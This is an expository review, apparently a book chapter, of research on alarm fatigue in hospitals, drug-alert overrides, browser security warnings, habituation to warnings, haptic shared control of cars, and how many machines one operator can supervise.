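Only 95 of the 10,085 alarms are correct, because safe cases are so much more common than dangerous ones. Detecting every dangerous case would still leave the share of correct alarms at about 1%. Cutting false alarms from 10% of safe cases to 1% would raise it to 8.7%.

The alarm is still informative, because it makes danger about nine times as likely as before, while silence lowers the chance to only about 1 in 18,000. By the rule in the discussion of complacency, checking an alarm is worthwhile here if missing a danger would be more than about 106 times as bad as having to make the check. A missed cardiac arrest easily meets that threshold, but a missed minor drug interaction may not. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents' permission prompts if harmful actions are rare.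 Habituation doesn't depend on this calculation, so it can weaken a person's response even when checking would be worthwhile.

### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every patient-monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or one every eight minutes. A nurse who took one minute to check each audible alarm would spend more than three hours a day on a single bed.

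Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. A patient brushing their teeth can set off such an alarm. One patient with weak heart signals accounted for 45% of the alarms, which makes the average less representative. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites earlier research in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false.

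Many of the true alarms didn't require treatment either. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal rhythm, and 502 of them were true. One patient, whose implanted device quickly ended each episode, accounted for 334 of these. Of the other 168, only 12 were for episodes lasting at least 30 seconds, the point at which treatment guidelines apply. Roughly one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 300 signalled an episode that staff needed to treat. But all 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died, so nurses can't safely ignore these alarms even though most are false.

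Some of the alarms were easy to avoid. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute while the alarm limit was set at 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded, so their figures show that nurses had reason to discount alarms, not that they had habituated. They also describe a death in a US hospital, publicised in 2010, in which no one on the unit recalled hearing the low-heart-rate alarms that preceded the patient's cardiac arrest. Federal investigators attributed this to alarm fatigue. Failing to hear an alarm fits habituation better than a deliberate decision to ignore it, although people can also forget an alarm they heard and dismissed.

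New monitoring equipment often adds to the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 found positive ones and four were mixed. In some cases, staff deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms. The count doesn't measure the size of the effects, but it suggests that better sensors don't solve the problem if the alerts still give staff nothing useful to do.

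### Drug alerts and reminders

Doctors who prescribe by computer override 49% to 96% of the safety alerts they see, according to the range cited by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Their own study used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. The software warned of drug interactions and allergies and issued reminders about care such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

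Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations. In the first, overload, people can't pick out the useful alerts from too many others. In the second, which they called desensitisation, people respond less to the same alert over time, which is what habituation would produce.

The results favoured overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per consultation, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or consultations made no difference, which is evidence against tiredness from workload. But these are comparisons between clinicians, so they don't prove that giving the same clinician one more reminder would lower acceptance by 30%. Clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted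 more reminders, possibly because their patients had more complicated conditions.

Ancker and colleagues looked for desensitisation by following six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu-vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. This is weak evidence against habituation, because the clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year and may have habituated to the format before the new reminders arrived.

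Other research that Ancker and colleagues cite is mixed:

- In a randomised study, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.
- In a randomised trial of public health messages, the odds of recalling a message's content dropped by 41% for each additional message per week.
- A systematic review found no relation across studies between the number of drug alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

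The first result fits habituation, although the doctors may also have learned that the alerts were rarely useful to them. The second fits overload.

None of these results shows whether the overrides were mistakes. In the worked example, a perfect doctor would override 99% of the alerts, because 99% are false. A doctor who accepted 95 alerts at random would have the same override rate but would catch only about one of the 95 dangers. Somebody has to review the individual decisions to tell these doctors apart.

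Ancker and colleagues didn't do this for their 1.6 million alerts and reminders. They note that many overrides are appropriate, because clinicians often know things that the software can't get from the record. But they also cite cases in which overrides led to medication errors and deaths. In one small study they describe, experts reviewed patients' charts for inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts. The only factor linked to these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence of harm than a high override rate, because it links excess alerts to bad decisions.

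Clinicians' responses to repeated alerts also look more like judgement than inattention. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year, compared with 58% after accepting the first one. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, after adjustment for factors such as the complexity of their patients. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may rely more on the software because they have less training in pharmacology.

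Researchers sometimes define alert fatigue partly by the behaviour it is meant to explain. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of medication alerts, treats raised override rates as one dimension of alert fatigue, so a doctor who correctly rejects a run of useless alerts appears fatigued. The review describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than those who received fewer than 10. Because the study relied partly on nurses' own reports and compared the nurses at a single point in time, it can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

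### Browser warnings

Web browsers offer a better test, because some of their warnings are almost always right and others are often wrong. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied 25.4 million warnings shown in people's own browsers and measured how often users clicked through, which means dismissing the warning and continuing to the website.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
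| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser can't confirm the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings came from a list with very few errors, whereas a badly configured but harmless website could trigger an SSL warning. Earlier research had found such false warnings on a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites. People heeded the more reliable warnings more often, which is consistent with their discounting warnings according to how often they were wrong. The low clickthrough rates contradict the belief that users ignore every security warning. Laboratory studies had encouraged that belief, but in one study 46% of the participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

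Clickthrough rates for Chrome's and Firefox's SSL warnings differed by 37 percentage points. Firefox's warning showed a picture of a policeman and used the word "untrusted", which probably deterred some people. Akhawe and Felt doubted that this was the main reason, because the two browsers' malware and phishing warnings also looked different but had much closer clickthrough rates. Chrome blocked access to some important sites when their certificates failed, and the figures excluded those cases, which could explain up to 15 points of the gap.

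Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one suspicious site but visits another nine times. Firefox shows two warnings, one for each site, and the user clicks through one, or 50%. Chrome shows ten and the user clicks through nine, or 90%. Some of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates may therefore come from how they count decisions, although repeated warnings could also have made Chrome users pay less attention.

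Chrome's users clicked through the most common SSL error more often and more quickly than the others:

| SSL error in Chrome | Share of SSL warnings | Clicked through | Time within which about half the click-throughs occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown issuer of the certificate | 56% | 82% | 1.7 s |
| Certificate for a different site name | 25% | 63% | 2.2 s |
| Expired certificate | 18% | 57% | 2.7 s |

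Akhawe and Felt interpret the speed of users' clicks as a sign of warning fatigue. That speed fits habituation, but a user who has correctly learned that the common error is usually harmless would also click quickly, so click data can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Brain scans and a staged app store

Researchers have observed habituation more directly by measuring how the brain responds to a warning before the person clicks. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen linked to brain activity. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with later exposures. It dropped less for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time.

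That study covered a single session, but in the first of their two experiments, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each and rated how severe they were. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others appeared once with a warning symbol, once with a red background, once with a jiggle and once with a zoom.

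Brain activity and eye movements both declined as the warnings were repeated. The average number of fixations, or places where the eyes paused, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to stop the decline. The decline was smaller for the changing warnings. This difference is the best evidence that habituation was the cause, because the two kinds of warning appeared in random order in the same sessions, so tiredness should have affected both equally.

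People in a scanner had no reason to act on the warnings, so the second experiment measured behaviour. Vance and colleagues set up an app store and told students it belonged to somebody else. On each of 15 weekdays, the students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must not accept, such as permission to delete their photos, and they knew they could lose course credit for accepting too many.

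At first, the students rejected 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings changed rejected 76%. The statistical model shows how a small effect accumulates. For warnings that never changed, the odds of rejecting a risky app after n warnings were roughly:

odds = e^(2.082 − 0.027n)

Each warning reduced the odds by only 2.7%, but students saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, or about 71 in all. Together, these lowered the odds from 8 to 1 down to 1.2 to 1, or from a probability of 89% to 54%, close to the measured values. Changing warnings reduced the odds by about 1.2% each.

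False alarms are unlikely to have led the students to discount the warnings, because more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission and the students knew which permissions these were. They may still have learned that nothing bad happened when they accepted one, since the apps were safe. Some may also have tired of looking for another app. But neither explanation accounts for the difference between the two groups, who faced the same permissions and the same consequences. The results cover the 102 students who took part for at least seven days and exclude the 32 who dropped out earlier.

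### Countermeasures and how long they last

Removing low-value alerts is the most obvious remedy, but it can lower the override rate without making anyone pay more attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. If the pharmacists had received 1,000 alerts and accepted 70, removing 500 that they always overrode would have produced the same fall, because they would still have accepted 70 of the remaining 500. Removing useless alerts still saves time, but to show that it also restores attention, a hospital would have to track responses to the alerts it kept for long enough to rule out a temporary improvement.

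Ancker and colleagues suggest reducing repeats first, which made up about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts. Their data make this plausible, but they didn't test it. Firefox similarly stops warning users about sites they have chosen to trust, so a user who trusts a site by mistake may not get another warning.

Tiering gives severe alerts a more intrusive form than minor ones. The intensive care monitors in San Francisco already did this, with continuous beeps for a crisis, two beeps for a warning, one for an advisory and silent text for the rest. This kept 85% of the alarms silent, but the audible ones still averaged 187 per bed per day. One reason was that the hospital had moved accelerated ventricular rhythm, which doesn't require treatment, from the manufacturer's silent setting to the two-beep one. Drew and colleagues examined 4,361 alarms for this rhythm and found that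 95% were false. When a tier contains many such alarms, staff learn that its signal rarely matters.

According to the review of medication alerts, single-site studies have shown that it is feasible to tier alerts, to require doctors to justify overriding a severe alert, and to use machine learning to suppress alerts according to how each prescriber responds. Feasibility is a low standard, and software that learns from a doctor's responses may suppress an important alert because the doctor has habituated to it.

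Changing a warning's appearance has the clearest experimental support, with a 21-point advantage in adherence after three weeks. It only slowed the decline, and adherence in that group still fell by 11 points. Vance and colleagues also introduced new designs every four days, so a product with only a few variations might do worse. The experiment doesn't show what happens after months. Intensive care staff need to recognise an alarm by its sound, which limits how much a designer can vary it.

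People can also miss a change in a warning's content. Vance and colleagues describe an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people rapidly dismissed the same dialogue box many times before its content changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a later experiment, showing the box more often cut the proportion who noticed to about a third.

Designers have therefore tried to make people attend to the key fact before they can proceed. Extra clicks alone don't seem to achieve this. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome's users dismissed theirs more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as necessary.

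Where the key fact appears may matter more. Chrome stated the type of SSL error in the main warning, and its click-through rates for an unknown issuer and an expired certificate differed by 24 percentage points. Firefox listed the error in a second box that users reached after they had begun to dismiss the warning. For each common error, between 80% and 88% of these users went ahead. The browsers differed in other ways, so this comparison supports putting the fact first but doesn't prove that doing so works.

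A laboratory study from 2007, also described by Vance and colleagues, randomised the position of the answer buttons so that people couldn't click from memory. Participants who saw this warning ignored it less often in risky situations than those who saw a conventional one. But the study didn't follow them over days or weeks, and people could get used to finding the right button without reading the warning.

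## Haptic and shared control

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same controls at the same time, with no handover between them. Designers try to keep the person at the controls so that a warning does not have to draw their attention back from something else. When the person and machine interact through forces that the person can feel, usually on a steering wheel or joystick, engineers call it haptic shared control or haptic guidance.

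De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, contrast shared control with traded control, in which person and machine do the same task at different times. Level 3 driving and automatic emergency braking are both traded control. A driver who watches while the car steers itself is only supervising by this definition, though people often say that the driver "shares control" with the car.

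### Two torques on one wheel

Under shared control, the driver's hands, the machine's motor and the road all exert torque on the steering wheel. The simplest rule for the motor is:

machine torque = K(θ_target − θ_actual)

Here θ_actual is the wheel's current angle, and θ_target is the angle that would keep the car on the path the machine has calculated. The motor behaves like a spring, exerting no torque when the wheel is at the target angle and pulling harder the further the driver turns away from it. The spring's stiffness, K, represents the machine's authority. The driver steers unaided if K is zero, and the machine steers alone if K is so high that nobody can overpower the motor. In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) call this quantity the level of haptic authority and stress that a designer can choose any value between these extremes.

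The driver's arms also act like a spring, pulling the wheel towards the angle the driver intends. If the road's torque is small enough to ignore, the wheel settles at an average of the two angles, weighted by stiffness:

θ = (K_driver × θ_driver + K × θ_target) ÷ (K_driver + K)

Suppose the machine's target is straight ahead, and the driver wants to turn the wheel 20 degrees to avoid a fallen branch. The wheel has a radius of 20 cm, and the driver's arms have a stiffness of 0.5 newton metres (N·m) per degree. All these numbers are invented.

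| | Low K (0.1 N·m per degree) | High K (1 N·m per degree) |
|---|---|---|
| Torque needed to hold the wheel at 20° | 2 N·m | 20 N·m |
| Force at the rim | 10 N, about the weight of 1 kg | 100 N, about the weight of 10 kg |
| Angle reached if the driver steers with the usual stiffness | 16.7° | 6.7° |
| Error if the driver lets go and the road pushes with 1 N·m | 10° | 1° |

With the low K, the driver can override the machine with one hand. With the high K, a driver who makes the usual movement turns the wheel only a third as far as intended and may hit the branch. The driver can compensate by tensing the arm muscles, which raises K_driver, but must do so in time. A weak spring gives little help to a driver who has stopped steering, as the last row shows, so designers don't simply choose a low K.

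Griffiths and Gillespie described this trade-off in 2005, in an early study of a steering wheel with such a spring. Abbink and colleagues found that researchers had mostly chosen a stiffness by trial and error.

### From the horse to the variable spring

The best-known description of shared control comes from a NASA report, *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, in which Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) proposed the horse as a model for automated vehicles. A horse can find its own way when the rider's attention lapses. The rider feels through the reins what the horse is doing and can tighten them to impose a direction. Abbink and colleagues describe a later flight-simulator version with two settings. With loose reins, the stick was stiff around the machine's path and the pilot mainly felt what the machine was doing. With tight reins, the stick was less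 stiff and the pilot had most of the authority. If the pilot kept up a firm input on loose reins, the system switched to tight reins.

De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*, distrust the horse-and-rider metaphor because it describes two living creatures. A horse avoids trees to protect itself, but a guidance system only converts sensor readings into a force, so its motor can pull the wheel towards an obstacle that the sensors have missed.

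Abbink and colleagues turned the idea into four requirements. The person should always remain in control, though authority can shift smoothly. They should receive continuous feedback about the automation, interact with it continuously, and perform better or work less hard as a result. Engineers have tried to meet these requirements with designs that differ in when the spring acts and whether its stiffness changes.

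Continuous guidance applies a spring-like force all the time, even when the driver is steering well. Other systems apply force only when the person reaches the edge of a safe band. A car might apply no torque until it is half a metre from the centre of the lane, and a surgical robot can resist the surgeon when the instrument approaches tissue it must not touch. De Winter and Dodou don't count this as shared control, because the person works unaided most of the time, but it is the kind of help they recommend.

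In a gradual transfer of authority, K changes. A lane-keeping system that Abbink and colleagues built at Delft University of Technology stiffened the wheel as the car neared the edge of its lane. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) describes a simulator system that estimated the driver's grip from the electrical activity of the forearm muscles. In the version that reduced K when the driver gripped harder, drivers used relatively little torque and turned the wheel less. A designer could apply the same principle to a handover by lowering K over several seconds instead of switching the motor off.

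### Comparisons with manual driving

Most experiments compare shared control with unaided driving, and shared control usually does well. Abbink and colleagues report that Griffiths and Gillespie's guidance improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the driver's need to look at the road by about 29%. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) reports a simulator experiment in which 18 people made double lane changes, both while attentive and while distracted. Guidance that adapted to the driver's muscle activity reduced workload and the risk of leaving the lane, compared with both manual driving and fixed-strength guidance.

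Help in emergencies matters more for safety than neat lane keeping. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) describes an experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact with an obstacle. The drivers hit 15.2% of the obstacles with guidance and 21.2% without it.

Della Penna and colleagues tested a system that Abbink and colleagues also describe. When an object appeared in the car's path, the system lowered the steering stiffness around the angle that led to it. In very urgent cases the stiffness became negative, so the motor pushed the wheel away from that angle and the driver had to tense their arms to keep going straight. The driver still chose whether to pass on the left or the right, and the motor then helped complete the turn. In a simulator, drivers crashed less often than without support, used less force and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner. But the system had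 to detect the object, so the result doesn't apply to obstacles that the automation misses.

Similar results exist in teleoperation, where a person controls a robot from a distance. In 1993, Rosenberg tested simulated surfaces that constrained the operator's hand, and Abbink and colleagues report that the best of these designs improved performance by up to 70%. A robot's workspace is easier to map in advance than a road, so designers can be more confident that the forces point in the right direction.

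De Winter and Dodou find such results unsurprising, because some of these systems would steer accurately even if the driver let go. They argue that if the goal is accuracy with little effort, full automation achieves it better. Supporters of shared control reply that its purpose is to keep people ready to catch the automation's errors. To test that claim, researchers have to compare shared control with on-off automation and then make the automation fail.

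### Comparisons with on-off automation

Few researchers have compared shared control with on-off handover, and de Winter and colleagues cited only two examples in 2022. In *Highly automated driving*, the simulator study mentioned earlier, 30 drivers took over by one of these two methods. With shared control, they kept a steadier position in the lane but passed closer to obstacles, and in critical situations driver and motor pushed against each other more.

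In a more recent experiment, the automation failed without warning. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane rural road, repeatedly overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles approached. Participants could steer but not brake. Each made four runs with shared control and four with traded control. With traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 N·m of torque, and gradually resumed after the driver had applied none for more than a second. In every automated run, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist at some point, and the driver had to prevent the collision.

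The main differences, in standard deviations, were:

| | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure | 1.33 shorter |
| Greatest torque the driver used | 0.57 lower |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 longer |
| Opposing torques from driver and machine | No significant difference |

The large difference in reaction time is less reliable than it looks because George and colleagues measured it differently in the two conditions. They stopped timing when the driver's torque began to oppose the machine's under shared control, but based the endpoint on the change in authority under traded control. Time to collision is a fairer test because they calculated it the same way for both, and its advantage was modest (p = 0.03).

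George and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They deliberately used simple versions of both systems, without features such as takeover requests. They also told the participants that the automation might cause collisions, and it failed in all eight runs, so nobody had reason to become complacent. The experiment supports the claim that shared control helps an alert driver correct a bad steering movement, but it provides little evidence about a driver who has trusted the system for months.

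What the driver feels also depends on the kind of failure. When the machine steers towards a motorcyclist, the driver feels the wheel move the wrong way. When it fails to detect an obstacle straight ahead, its target doesn't change and neither does the force on the wheel. A driver who hasn't seen the obstacle feels nothing unusual, and one who has seen it will feel the motor resist the swerve. On the Swedish test track described earlier, where drivers hit an object that the automation didn't respond to, having their hands on the wheel made no difference. This suggests that touch can't replace looking at the road, but it doesn't refute shared control, because those drivers were supervising rather than steering.

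### Conflict between driver and machine

Conflict between driver and guidance is the best documented objection. When Griffiths and Gillespie placed objects in the middle of the path, their guidance kept pulling drivers back towards the centre. The drivers worked harder and hit more objects than when driving manually. In a Delft experiment on bends, drivers sometimes fought the guidance because they would have taken a different path. In an abstract steering task, Abbink and Mulder found that high stiffness (K) generally improved performance and reduced effort, but increased workload when the person's steering conflicted with the machine's.

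Changing lanes causes a conflict in normal driving because the spring pulls towards the centre of the old lane. Tsoi and colleagues let the system switch its target to the new lane according to the surroundings and the force the driver applied. Drivers felt as if they were pushing the car over a small hill, which was lower if they had used the turn signal. They could change lanes comfortably and still have the benefits of lane keeping. This works for manoeuvres that the designer has foreseen, which may not include swerving around a branch.

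Conflict also affects what drivers believe about the machine. In the experiment by George and colleagues, the more the two torques opposed each other, the less likely people were to feel that the car had understood their intentions. The car was only following a path recorded in advance, so a well-tuned motor can give drivers a false impression of cooperation.

### After-effects and reliance

People adapt to a steady force, and the adaptation remains for a while after the force stops. De Winter and Dodou describe experiments in which participants learned to reach straight for a target while a robotic device pushed their hand sideways. When the researchers unexpectedly switched the force off, the hand curved in roughly a mirror image of the original error. A driver who is used to guidance might similarly steer wrongly for a moment after it stops. Even without adaptation, a driver pushing with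 20 N·m against a stiff wheel, as in the example above, will swerve if the motor cuts out.

The evidence for lasting dependence on guidance comes from research on learning. In a 1994 experiment by Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, participants moved a lever to a target they couldn't see. For one group, a block stopped the lever at the target in 83% of practice trials. For the other, the block appeared in half of the trials at first and in 16% by the end. Both groups were accurate when the block was there, but without it the group that had received more guidance did worse, especially after a night's sleep and with a new target.

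This is rather distant from driving, since a driver can see the road and overpower the guidance. In a closer experiment by Marchal-Crespo and colleagues, which de Winter and Dodou also cite, people learning to steer a simulated vehicle benefited more from guidance that acted only as needed than from guidance of fixed strength. But they were learners, and experienced drivers may not be affected in the same way. Abbink and colleagues expected the opposite, that feeling the machine's actions would help people keep their skills and notice errors, but acknowledged that nobody had proved it. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow drivers for months and then test them with the guidance off.

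De Winter and Dodou also predicted that people would rely on shared control more than on full automation, where their job is clearly to monitor. Comfortable guidance makes it easy for the driver to yield. The distracted drivers in the 2021 simulator experiment partly fit this prediction, because they tended to loosen their grip and follow the guidance when its strength was fixed. They also completed the lane change faster, so reliance had some benefit while the guidance was correct.

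### Who is responsible?

It is clear in principle who is steering with on-off automation, even if drivers sometimes get it wrong. Under shared control, the machine's authority can range from almost none to almost complete, and the driver can judge it only from a single force. De Winter and Dodou argue that in a dangerous moment a driver may not know whether to follow the force or resist it, but they give no direct evidence of such confusion.

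Comments from participants in George and colleagues' simulator study suggest that both shared and traded control can weaken a driver's sense of responsibility. One driver felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force certain movements, and also when the car could have completed the manoeuvre without help. Another felt less responsible when traded control left nothing to do with the wheel. These are individual remarks from people who faced no real risk. In the partly automated cars now on sale, the driver remains legally responsible however strongly the steering motor pulls.

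### Cars that let the driver steer

Some partial-automation systems already include a limited form of shared control. With cooperative steering, lane centring stays on while the driver moves the car within its lane, for instance to keep away from a lorry. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 US owners for IIHS. At the time, the Ford and Nissan systems in the survey were cooperative, while the Tesla and General Motors systems switched lane centring off when the driver steered.

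The owners watched videos filmed from a car like theirs and said what they would do with the automation on. This is how the owners of cooperative systems compared with the others:

| Situation | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would have no hands on the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| No other vehicles nearby | 36% more likely | No significant difference |
| Passing a trailer close to the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
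| Passing a trailer that had been swerving | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

These percentages make the differences look larger than they are in absolute terms. In the swerving-trailer scenario, about 10% of owners of the non-cooperative systems would have had no hands on the wheel, compared with about 5% of other owners. The answers are also only stated intentions, and people who buy a Nissan may differ from people who buy a Tesla in ways unrelated to steering. Mueller and colleagues did account for how often owners usually drove hands-free and how they would have steered without the system.

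Most owners in all four groups believed that their lane centring stayed on while they steered, but the Tesla and General Motors systems switch off. A driver who steers around a pothole and believes the car is still centring itself is confused about the mode, even though some researchers have argued that switching off is meant to prevent mode confusion. The Autopilot crashes discussed earlier, in which drivers had inadvertently switched off the automated steering, show how dangerous this can be. Cooperative steering avoids this confusion because it stays on while the driver steers, as most drivers already expect.

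Drivers may not want to share the work, though. Only 13% to 18% of each group preferred to be involved in steering, while 66% to 76% preferred to let the system handle it. Drivers also have little to do on a straight motorway. A system that allows steering but doesn't require it can't share control with drivers who let go of the wheel. In IIHS's month-long trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, described in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, people who had got used to the lane centring were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

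Although De Winter and colleagues disagree about much of this subject, they settled on favouring traded control in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it came from a debate rather than an experiment.

### Where sharing is possible

Shared control needs a physical control that the person and the machine both use, and continuous action, so that the person is already moving with the machine when something goes wrong. The person must also be able to feel the machine's goal through the control. In one proposed aircraft design, the pilot feels the computer's actions as forces that disturb the stick, and has to hold the stick centred to let the computer steer. Abbink and colleagues think this makes it hard for pilots to know when to disagree, because they can't tell what the computer is contributing.

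Steering, flying by hand and guiding a surgical instrument meet these conditions. Sending an email or deleting a file does not, because an AI agent does it in one step, and a person can share the planning but not the action. Shared control also takes the person's full attention, so it doesn't help an employer who wants one operator to supervise several vehicles.

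## How many machines one person can supervise

Shared control ties a person to one machine. To supervise several, a person must be able to leave each one alone for a while, and robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines that allows.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a machine keeps performing acceptably after its user stops attending to it. In their example, a robot crosses a field of trees and rocks in the direction the user has set, and stops when it meets an obstacle. Its neglect time is the time until it stops. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it going again. Fan-out is the number of such machines one person can serve:

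fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a machine can work alone for 10 minutes (its neglect time) and each intervention takes 2 minutes, one person can supervise 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 machines, a number called the fan-out. The person can attend to five other machines while the first works alone. A Level 2 car has a neglect time of about zero, so its fan-out is 1.

Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but changing one often affects the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work unaided for much longer, but writing the instructions could take the user so long that the gain disappears. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the robot then gets less done.

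### Waiting for the operator

The answer of six machines requires perfect timing. The person never rests, and each machine needs help at the moment the previous one is fixed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people supervising drones, added the time that machines spend waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

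A machine may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one, or wait unnoticed because the operator has lost situation awareness. The operator then has to understand the problem before acting, as in any takeover. Cummings and Mitchell count this re-orientation as part of interaction time. If waiting and re-orientation add 3 minutes to each intervention in the example, the fan-out falls from 6 to 3 (10 ÷ 5 + 1).

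A designer can't simply look up the waiting time, because queues grow with the number of machines. Suppose the machines need help at random moments, after 10 minutes on average, and each intervention takes 2 minutes on average. The operator notices every request at once and needs no extra time to re-orient. If both times follow an exponential distribution, a standard queueing model gives these results:

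| Machines | Operator busy | Average wait before help begins | Machines working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.3 minutes | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 minutes | 4.6 |

Going from six machines to eight nearly doubles the wait, adds little work, and leaves the operator almost no idle time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, a fifth machine would keep the operator busy 72% of the time, so the practical limit is about four, even with perfect awareness.

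### Experiments with simulated drones

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version of the formula on 12 people, most of them military officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy a series of targets. The drones followed their routes automatically, but the operators had to change the plans when new threats or targets appeared. Each operator used one of four planning displays, with three people assigned to each. The simplest display was a table of text. With the most automated one, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

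Most of the delay came from problems that operators hadn't noticed. These accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, even though waiting time included the time operators spent solving problems. Queues accounted for much less. Adding the delays to the formula lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The smallest drop was with the most automated display, where operators only had to veto the weapons and adjust the plans.

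One display meant to help operators made their performance worse. It highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes. Its users fixated on perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed attention at that moment. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators weren't effectively controlling even their four drones.

With three people per display, the exact percentages mean little. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the delays don't translate into minutes on a real mission. The researchers inferred awareness from mouse clicks and time stamps. They counted a problem as unnoticed if the operator left it alone and was doing nothing else, so someone silently working out a solution might have looked unaware. The larger finding is more believable because it agrees with other research on people who monitor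 automation. A reliable way of telling these operators which drone was in trouble would have helped them more than a faster interface.

In earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite, operators controlled from 1 to 12 drones each, depending on how automated the drones were.

### Where the formula fails

The formula works best for machines that fail independently. When a power cut hit San Francisco, many driverless taxis stopped in the middle of busy streets, according to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* (2026). A shared cause like this creates a queue that can't be predicted from averages. If all six machines in the example stop at once, the last one waits 10 minutes for the operator, which is as long as it would normally run unaided.

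The number of machines one person can supervise also depends on whether a machine signals its own trouble. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that approaches its target quickly but is driving into a dead end. It is doing well by its own measure of progress, so it doesn't stop or ask for help. The user has to spot the mistake, which means checking on robots that seem fine. How long a person leaves a machine alone then depends on how long they think it can be trusted.

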